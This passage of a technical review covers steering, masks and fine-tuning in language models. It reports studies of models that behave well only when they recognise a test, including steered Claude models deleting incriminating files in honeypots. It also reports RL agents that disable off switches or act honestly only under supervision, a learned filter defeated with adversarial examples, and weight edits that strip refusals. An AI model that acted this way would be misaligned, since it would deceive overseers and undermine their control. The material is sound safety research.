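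The same vector that steered the model was almost useless for detecting recognition. Just before the model began to reason, the vector's median AUROC for predicting the symbol across four sets of prompts was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the other methods reached 0.717. Liu and Sreedhar had found the opposite, a distinction that they could read from a model's activations but not use to steer it. If a steered model stops mentioning tests, evaluators therefore have no reliable way to confirm that it has also stopped recognising them.

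This model organism is an imperfect stand-in for a model in a safety test. It used § more often when the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not when the original model had questioned the motive behind a request. Suspicion about motives is more relevant to tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests of this kind on a commercial model. The researchers first used decoding-time realignment to look for what training had changed, with the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, as the reference. At λ = 2, which doubles the difference between the two models' logits, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its response. It also became blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken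 user by offering a "reality check". Amplification can make a trained change easier to see, but it doesn't show what the model would do without that change.

Anthropic steered against 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness, subtracting one vector at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and another that introduced a real scenario.

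The main test used 100 *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Two further sets tested whether the model would sabotage research or go along with financial crime.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Sonnet 4 misbehaves, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
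| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

Every vector made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but most raised misbehaviour to no more than 5%, and some did not raise it at all. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, and notes that the steered model never misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. The gap between the two models on research sabotage is too large to be chance, but the gap in the honeypots could be due to chance, because a rate of 8% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 5 points.

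In one honeypot, emails showed that the model had shared a company's techniques with students and that a compliance scan would soon find the files. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and did not mention being tested. With one vector subtracted, it finished its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's choice even when the model doesn't mention it, but a single example could have other explanations.

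Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which comes close to the four-way comparison needed to measure an interaction. The earlier snapshot mentioned tests less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Steering increased its misbehaviour more than the final model's, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Later training had therefore improved the model's behaviour in a way that persisted when steering suppressed evaluation awareness.

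In another experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, using 50 sets of instructions. Subtracting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature or the vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The increases came mostly from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted. In one case, the steered model trained a content filter on user data marked "Do Not Use" while saying that this broke the rules.

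### Later Claude models

By the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had made the method more systematic. An automated pipeline generated matched prompts for three concepts: recognising a test, having one's output monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each concept's vector at all layers, at a strength of 10% of the typical activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting that did not noticeably damage the model's output.

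In automated audits, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misbehaviour. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model rose most, while deception and compliance with harmful system prompts rose less. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the released model might respond differently.

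Anthropic also checked the audits for unspoken awareness of being tested, using a tool that translates the model's activations into short descriptions. Of the audited turns, 7.6% showed some awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts of employees' coding sessions, only about 0.3% of turns showed any awareness. So if steering removes only this awareness, it should bring the model's state during a test closer to its state in ordinary use.

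Evaluation awareness has continued to grow. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) notes that a judge found evidence that awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

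A small experiment that changed the prompt instead of steering suggests that the effect can now be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one honeypot task. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

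### Does steering reveal the behaviour or create it?

Hua and colleagues could compare their steered model with its known behaviour in deployment. Nobody has such a reference for Claude in a honeypot, because the situations are invented and their real equivalents are rare. When steered Claude deletes the files, it may be doing what it would do if it thought the situation was real. The vector may also have impaired its judgement or pushed it directly towards misconduct.

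Steering with random vectors tests whether general damage to the model could explain the misbehaviour. On the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, Anthropic steered against ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features, and the model never misbehaved. If each ran on all 100 prompts, that is 0 cases in 1,000, compared with 8–9% for the most effective vectors. The control is less conclusive for the four vectors made from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same length. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the control vectors from pairs of prompts on neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, so they are a closer match for vectors made from prompt pairs. These controls had either smaller effects than the most effective awareness vector or no statistically significant effect.

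Comparison with random vectors cannot rule out a side effect specific to the vector being tested. A vector for evaluation awareness might also contain a component for ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting the vector would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad conduct. But Li and colleagues found that a vector's meaning poorly predicted its effect on refusals, so a neutral label is weak evidence against such a side effect.

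Steering might also make the model deliberate less. In Mythos Preview, vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed, which are unrelated to testing, led the model to think less before acting and to take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration or caution, also unrelated to testing, had the opposite effects. The steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud about the decision, although the unsteered model usually reasons aloud when it misbehaves. Evaluators could check this explanation by comparing how much a model deliberates when steered with awareness vectors and with random ones.

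Another Mythos Preview result shows that a feature's effect can be very different from what its label suggests. Anthropic steered towards "unsafe and risky code" in a task where the model had searched for login credentials without permission. Moderate steering reduced the searching because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused more often. Steering away from the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model did the task by ordinary means. Getting the same effect from adding and subtracting a vector therefore doesn't always mean that steering has disrupted the model in general.

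Studying natural variation in behaviour avoids any disturbance from steering. Anthropic sampled ten unsteered responses per honeypot from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in four of the awareness features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the view that the features influence behaviour, but they explain only a small part of the variation.

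Even if steering removes evaluation awareness cleanly, the model's behaviour under steering may not match its behaviour in real use. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, raises the possibility that asking whether a request is a test is part of how a model recognises misuse. A user who lies about needing dangerous information and an evaluator who invents the same story write similar prompts. If the model would be just as suspicious of the real user, steering removes a defence that would have worked in deployment.

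### Models may also misbehave for the researchers' benefit

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that evaluation awareness can also make models behave badly, because a model that recognises a safety experiment produces the misconduct that the researchers seem to expect. If so, suppressing that awareness should make the model behave better, whereas it made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse.

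Baek and colleagues first asked models whether they were in an evaluation. Even when told in the system prompt that they were deployed, the models put a probability of 15% to 55% on the answer that they were being evaluated. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher raised this probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with prompts in an ordinary style.

Researchers steered GPT-OSS-20B with two groups of autoencoder features. One group related to pleasing evaluators, such as thinking about how someone will rate an answer, and the other to scheming, such as thinking about getting caught. Steering with either group made the model better at telling researchers' prompts from ordinary ones, by similar amounts. This suggests that a change in evaluation awareness isn't enough to identify which motive was at work.

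In a third experiment, fine-tuning for sycophancy made three of four models significantly better at detecting evaluation cues, while measures of misalignment rose by less than 5 points. This fits the sycophancy explanation, but it doesn't show that sycophancy causes misconduct in tests, and Baek and colleagues don't rule out scheming.

The effect of test awareness probably differs between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. They also cite a 2026 study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on answers. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the unsteered score is too favourable, so they must measure the direction of the effect for each model.

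### Removing an unwanted trait can remove knowledge too

Steering can also suppress a trait that training introduced by accident. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed *persona vectors* for this in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state made-up information as fact). Subtracting it during generation should weaken the trait.

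*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reports what else preventative steering removes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They expected the model to learn the facts, but thought it might also become more willing to state things it was unsure of, because new facts and invented ones are both unfamiliar to it.

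Fine-tuning did increase hallucination, and the researchers then tried two remedies. The first subtracted the hallucination vector whenever the fine-tuned model generated text. The second, *preventative steering*, added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already makes the model willing to state unfamiliar things, so the training examples put less pressure on the weights to produce that willingness. Removing the vector should then remove most of it.

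For each remedy, the researchers chose the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100.

| Model | Correct on the new facts | Hallucination | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | About 20 | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned | 93% | Higher | — |
| Fine-tuned, steered during generation | 37% | About 20 | Substantially worse |
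| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% | About 20 | Largely preserved |

Fine-tuning added 87 points of accuracy on the new facts. Steering during generation kept only 31 of those points (about 36%), while steering during fine-tuning kept 73 (about 84%). The original model scored above zero before fine-tuning because it could already guess a few answers from earlier events.

One explanation is that the new facts and the hallucinations depended on the same tendency to answer. Suppose the model states an answer only when this tendency scores above 3, and the score is 8 for a long-familiar fact, 4 for a newly learned one and 3.5 for a hallucination. After 1 is subtracted from every score, the model still states the old fact but no longer states the hallucination or the new fact.

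In the experiment, however, steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, which mostly covers things the model knew before fine-tuning. This suggests that steering at every layer did general damage, which probably also caused some of the 56-point loss on new facts. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much. Recording whether the steered model gave wrong answers or declined to answer would also help. If it mostly declined, the facts may still be stored in its weights and would return when the steering stopped.

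The researchers also applied preventative steering to medical training data that did not encourage bad traits. The steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination scores from their ordinary levels to about zero and hardly changed MMLU scores. A hallucination score near zero isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model can reach it by declining questions it would have answered correctly. MMLU might not reveal that loss because its questions are multiple-choice.

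## What happens when the control comes before or during training?

Preventative steering adds a vector during fine-tuning to change what a model learns. Masks and sampling settings can also be active during training, and they affect which outputs the model samples and which of its logits training changes. The behaviour can change again if the developer later removes the control or fine-tunes a model whose weights already contain it.

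### Training does not adjust an action that a mask forbids

Most of the evidence about masks in training comes from agents that learn to play games, where a mask rules out invalid moves. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain the effect with a policy that chooses among four actions. All four logits start at 1, so each action has a probability of 25%. The agent takes action 1 and earns a reward of 1. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, then changes each logit in proportion to

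reward × (cᵢ − pᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the probability of action i. The table shows the result with and without a mask on action 3.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Change in logit, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, with mask | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
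| Change in logit, with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the logit of action 3 with a large negative constant. The original logit has no effect on the outcome, so training doesn't adjust it. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. This holds because, in any state, the mask either keeps a logit or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The proof doesn't cover how the policy behaves without the mask.

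Suppose further training moves the three permitted logits to 3, 0 and 0. With the mask on, the agent takes action 1 about 91% of the time. The logit of action 3 is still 1, so if the developer removes the mask, the agent takes that action about 11% of the time and action 1 about 81%. In a real network, the actions share most of their weights, so the forbidden logit can also change while the others train.

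### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a point each time it harvested a resource and another when it brought the resource back to base. The mask limited which units it could command and which it could attack. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents without a mask and penalized them 0.01 points for every invalid action. Scores are averages over four training runs.

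| Map size | Mask in training and testing | Mask in training only | Penalty instead of a mask | Invalid unit choices per game, mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 150 |

Agents whose mask was removed after training did worse on larger maps, where more choices are invalid, but still did far better there than agents trained without a mask. A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the agent chose a valid unit roughly a quarter of the time. Random choice would have succeeded about 0.3% of the time, because usually only 2 of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command. Training had therefore raised the logits of useful choices well above those of most forbidden ones.

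Mistakes also do little harm in the game, because an invalid action only wastes a step. A language model has to continue from any unwanted token it writes, so the same error rate could do more damage.

### Why agents need the mask, and why they come to depend on it

The agents that received penalties failed on the larger maps for a reason that Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work out. Consider an agent in a dungeon where the action "descend" works only at a staircase. Everywhere else it achieves nothing, so training makes it less likely. The network uses the same features to recognise many different places, and the action therefore also becomes less likely at staircases the agent has yet to reach. After T training steps, its probability at such a staircase is at most

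e^(−K_T) / n

where n is the number of actions and K_T is the total suppression from all steps so far. With 43 actions and a K_T of 5, the limit is 0.016%. The proof assumes that logits are a linear function of fixed features, and that the staircase shares some of those features with the places the agent has visited.

In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, agents trained without a mask became less likely to descend at a staircase, with the measured probability falling from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed at roughly 50% or higher. The agents without a mask recovered once they had reached enough staircases by chance, and their final scores were close to those of the masked agents. The table gives average scores for the largest network design.

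| Training | Tested with the true masks | Tested without them |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | — | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, plus learning to predict validity | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agents trained with masks failed without them. The mask had already removed invalid actions during training, so nothing trained the network to tell valid actions from invalid ones. Zabounidis and colleagues solved this by adding outputs that predict whether each action is valid, using the true masks as training labels. In the last cell of the table, those predictions serve as the mask. The classifier's training had to give more weight to the errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, since a version that weighted every action equally scored only 21.2.

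The drop to −0.9 is much worse than the losses in the strategy game. One reason may be that the Craftax masks also rule out dangerous actions, such as walking into lava. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same network design also fell from 1.0 to 0.3 in a simple corridor task where the critical action was opening a door.

Neither study trained a language model, but the gradient argument still applies because language models also turn logits into probabilities with softmax. If a developer ran reinforcement learning with a JSON mask active, the opening words of a prose refusal would receive no direct learning signal. The refusals might return intact once the developer removed the mask, or changes to shared weights might have weakened them. Measuring refusals without the mask before and after training would show which had happened.

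### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Many things can override an agent's actions, such as a mask, a supervisor who steps in, or a faulty motor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse all such cases together by separating the action the policy chooses from the action the agent carries out. Whether the agent learns to avoid the override depends on what its learning algorithm optimises.

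Q-learning, a standard algorithm, looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of carrying out action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The number γ discounts later rewards, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is taken as if the agent will be free to take the best next action. The equation has no term for how often a supervisor will block that action, so the override doesn't change the solution. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches this solution as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every situation.

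Direct reward maximisation instead compares whole policies by their total reward, so it counts the reward lost when a policy is overridden. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for crossing a room and nothing if a supervisor stops it, which happens half the time. It averages 5 points. If it first disables its off switch, it loses 1 point but always gets across, so it averages 9.

| | Value of crossing directly | Value of disabling the switch first |
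|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 5 | 9 |

Q-learning leaves the switch alone, and direct maximisation disables it.

Sarsa, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum in the equation with the value of one next action. If the update uses the action the policy would choose, Sarsa ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. If it uses the action the agent carries out, Sarsa learns to avoid overrides in later steps but still ignores one in the current step.

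Experiments in small grid worlds agreed with the theory. Q-learning and the chosen-action version of Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the executed-action version disabled it. So did an evolution strategy, which maximises reward directly by testing variations of a policy. But ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another grid world, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the others avoided it.

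Langlois and Everitt also tested whether an agent would deceive a supervisor. The agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could complete its task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one point more in each. Whenever the agent entered reality, the supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty. The environment reversed the agent's choice of location 10% of the time. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

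| Algorithm | Chosen location | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and chosen-action Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Executed-action Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking, and it found this policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt call the low-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

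These results are weak evidence about any particular language model, because the convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every situation and action, and the experiments did not include the policy-gradient methods that developers mostly use for language models. Huang and Ontañón's proof does suggest that training should resemble direct maximisation if the update takes the mask into account, because training then follows the reward of the masked policy. Developers rely on the same principle when they train a model for later best-of-n selection. However, a model trained on the output of a filter could learn to get around the filter whenever that increased its reward. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier agent that did this by learning to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

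### Keeping the sampling mask in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models often involves a mask of its own, because top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. DeepSeek (2025) describes a problem with this in its report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The model writes a large batch of responses and then updates its weights several times, so it soon differs from the policy that wrote them. Training corrects for the difference with a ratio at every token:

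ratio = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the response

If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two and rescales them to 73.1% and 26.9%. Before the first update, the policy being trained is identical to the policy that wrote the response, so the ratio of their probabilities for each token should be 1. If the software applies top-p only to the policy that wrote the response, the ratio for the most likely token is 66.5/73.1, or 0.91, and the training process would treat this difference as a change in the policy.

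According to DeepSeek, this mismatch destabilises training. To prevent this, it saves each mask during sampling and applies the same mask to the current policy when computing the update. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with saved masks kept the model's language consistent during training, but gives no figures for the benefit.

Huang and Ontañón measured a similar mismatch in the strategy game by training agents that sampled with the mask but computed their updates without it. These agents' policies changed much more between updates than those of correctly masked agents. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for correctly masked agents. But the mismatch didn't always lower the final score. On the smallest map, the mismatched agents averaged 59.6 because they learned to cross the map for extra resources.

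When the masks are saved, an excluded token gets no direct learning signal at that position, so the trained model might come to depend on top-p. It probably depends on top-p less than the Craftax agents depended on their masks, because top-p excludes different tokens in different contexts. Comparing the trained model at several top-p settings would show how strong the dependence is.

### Training a model to behave normally under steering

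Steering vectors can play a part in training too. In 2024, steering a model strongly enough to make it safer also made its ordinary answers worse. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, attributed this to the model never having met such vectors in training. Their method, *KL-then-steer*, exposes it to them and minimises

average over vectors v of KL(trained model with v added ‖ original model without v)

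on ordinary, harmless prompts. At each training step, the software usually picks a concept such as crime or anger, builds a vector from sentences about it, and adds the vector at a random strength, which can be negative. The model learns to answer as the original would have answered without the vector. Some steps use no vector, so that the model also keeps its normal behaviour when nobody steers it.

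Taken to its limit, this training would teach the model to ignore every vector, making steering useless. In practice, steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Stickland and colleagues explain that the training used ordinary questions, so its effect did not extend to such unusual prompts.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering the trained model with a vector made from good and bad responses to harmful requests. Jailbreaks succeeded 44% less often than against the original model, which would cut the success rate from roughly 20% to about 11%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by only 1.5%. A vector against sycophancy also worked well on the same trained model, so a developer can add a new vector later without retraining. AlphaSteer has since achieved a similar separation between harmless and harmful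 prompts without changing the model's weights.

### Using a direction only during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a technique from 2025, uses steering to keep an unwanted trait from developing. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. To prevent this, researchers find directions in the activations that represent misaligned concepts, then remove them throughout fine-tuning. The resulting models gave aligned answers to those questions.

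Once the technique removes a direction from an activation, moving the original activation along that direction doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component along it. Training therefore cannot improve the model's predictions by making earlier layers write more strongly in that direction. It could still produce the same trait through other directions, since some traits, such as refusal, occupy several. Preventative steering has a similar aim but adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it.

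A steering vector can also help a model learn a skill. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) ran a model on both the reference answer and its own answer to each training question, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. They rotated the activations in a middle layer slightly towards this difference during fine-tuning and used no vector at test time.

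Over three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 62.8% accuracy on GSM8K with the method, up from 58.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding random vectors instead lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a single run, so the direction mattered. Accuracy on one programming benchmark hardly changed.

Adding the vector again at test time made the trained model worse, even though the model had been trained with it. Training had changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector, with a cosine similarity of about −0.05. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers during training, which left the weights to learn what makes an answer correct. The game agents, by contrast, did worse without the control, possibly because their masks supplied something essential to the task, while a maths answer can be correct in almost any style.

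### Training the weights and the steering together

Steering can also stay in place after training. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained weight changes and steering together and used both afterwards. Their steering is a small learned function that computes a shift from the current activations, rather than one fixed vector. Without the weight changes, steering came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, with only about 0.04% as many trained parameters. It makes sense that direct shifts can replace small weight changes, since those mostly act by shifting activations.

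However, fine-tuning and steering are not equivalent. A network layer typically adds the result of its calculation, F(x), to its input, x, and outputs the sum. In a simplified case, fine-tuning can change F(x) but not x, while steering after the addition changes the whole sum. If fine-tuning triples F(x) and steering then doubles the sum, the output is 2x + 6F(x), which neither method could produce alone.

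When Adila and colleagues trained steering and a LoRA weight update together, the two learned nearly the same directions, and combining them helped little. They therefore restricted the steering to directions perpendicular to the weight update. Across three small models and three benchmarks, joint training beat both LoRA alone and steering alone in six of the nine cases with this constraint, and in three without it. On GSM8K, for example, Gemma-3-1B scored 22.6% with LoRA, 21.6% with steering, 22.8% with unconstrained joint training and 24.4% with constrained joint training.

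Joint training also used more trained parameters than either component alone. A larger LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the joint method, beat constrained joint training in three of the nine cases and tied in one, so combining the two helps only modestly. The benchmarks measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the combination affects refusals.

### Fine-tuning a model with steering built into its weights

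Developers can make some kinds of steering permanent. Many of a network's weight matrices W write their output directly into the activations. Removing a direction d (of length 1) from that output is the same as replacing the matrix with

W′ = W − d dᵀW

The edited model then behaves as though someone were steering it all the time. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning reverses such edits. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the edited models further with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. SFT used OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and answers in which roughly 0.1% of answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning used a different set of prompts and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.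 The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Original, then SFT | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 99% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 99% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 96% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 98% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 79% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
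| Average | 90% | 94% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

The edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT and 2% after reinforcement learning, according to the researchers' measure, which compares each model with its original refusal rate. Unedited models given the same SFT are a better baseline, because measuring an interaction requires comparing edited and unedited models both before and after training. Edited models refused 84 percentage points less often than unedited ones before SFT and 33 points less often after it, so about 39% of the effect remained. The choice of baseline matters most for SOLAR. After SFT, its refusal rate was 62% with the edit and 79% without it, so the edit still had an effect, although 62% looks like a full recovery when compared with the original rate.

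A second edit amplified a direction for brevity, which cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Answers averaged 69 tokens after SFT and 59 after reinforcement learning. Unedited models averaged 96 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, so that training alone does not explain how short the edited models' answers were. Glass and colleagues think brevity survived SFT better than the loss of refusals did because little in the data opposed it. However, SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, and the explanation is untested because the researchers did not vary how much of the data opposed each edit.

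The edit itself was nearly intact in every model. To check, the researchers measured how strongly the weights write along the edited direction:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

ρ is 0 if fine-tuning restored none of this strength and 1 if it restored all of it. The average was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. A developer who checked only the weights would conclude that the edit was still working, even in a model that had gone back to refusing most harmful requests.

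We do not know how the refusals returned. The models may have used other refusal directions that the edit did not remove, or fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism for refusing. Computing a new refusal direction in the fine-tuned models and comparing it with the old one would help distinguish these explanations. So would removing the old direction again, which should have little effect if refusal no longer depends on it.

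SFT and reinforcement learning may have produced different results because SFT gives the model finished refusals to imitate, however unlikely the edited model is to write one. Reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only if the model produces it, and most of the edited models refused fewer than one harmful request in ten. Glass and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the two kinds of training also used different data and settings. Running both on the same prompts, with some refusals added to the reinforcement-learning samples, would test whether the lack of refusals caused the difference.

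## What happens when several controls are stacked?

A company might watermark its assistant's text, sample with top-p, force the output into a schema and keep the best of several drafts, all for the same request. Testing each control alone doesn't show what they do together, because each one acts on text or probabilities that the others have already changed.

Even the order of the controls can matter. In the earlier three-token example, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token, which has a probability of 9%. If another control then adds 2 to that token's logit, its probability stays at 0%. If that control acts first, the third token's probability rises to 42% and top-p keeps all three tokens.

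*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found similar order effects among lasting changes to a model. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of methods for editing knowledge, removing dangerous knowledge and compressing the model. The order in which the methods were applied often changed how well they worked, and general benchmarks were a poor measure of whether two methods had worked together.

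### Adding steering vectors together

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme. They tested them in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then compared four ways of combining vectors:

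- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- **Tuned mean:** average the vectors at their tuned strengths.
- **Unit norm:** scale each vector to length one, average them and multiply by a shared strength.

A single vector scored about 76 out of 100 for expressing its style in Qwen and 72 in Llama. The table shows the average for two vectors used together.

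| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of style, and only the unit-norm method kept the text coherent. The tuning may explain much of the incoherence. Many vectors were probably already tuned close to the strength at which text becomes incoherent, so adding two at full strength exceeded that limit. The orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods reverted to the different-layers method whenever the two vectors had been tuned for different layers, which makes these three methods look more alike than they are.

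The researchers then applied up to four vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries. Even alone, many vectors worked less well on these tasks than on the short questions used to build them. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or less for style, on a scale from −2 to 2. Text from the unit-norm method became more coherent as vectors were added, while the other methods produced incoherent text.

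Weaker steering accounts for some of the unit-norm method's loss of style. The method's shared strength was twice the typical length of a vector. Averaging divides that strength among the vectors, so each is applied at about its natural length when two are combined and at about half that length when four are. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as the number of vectors grows.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with four Llama and Qwen chat models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at the layer that suited it. A vector for the output language combined well with one that weakens refusals, so adding a harmless vector doesn't necessarily weaken a harmful one's effect. Combining language with brevity was less reliable and generally worked less well than asking for both in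 the prompt. Combining all three vectors worked, but results varied more between languages.

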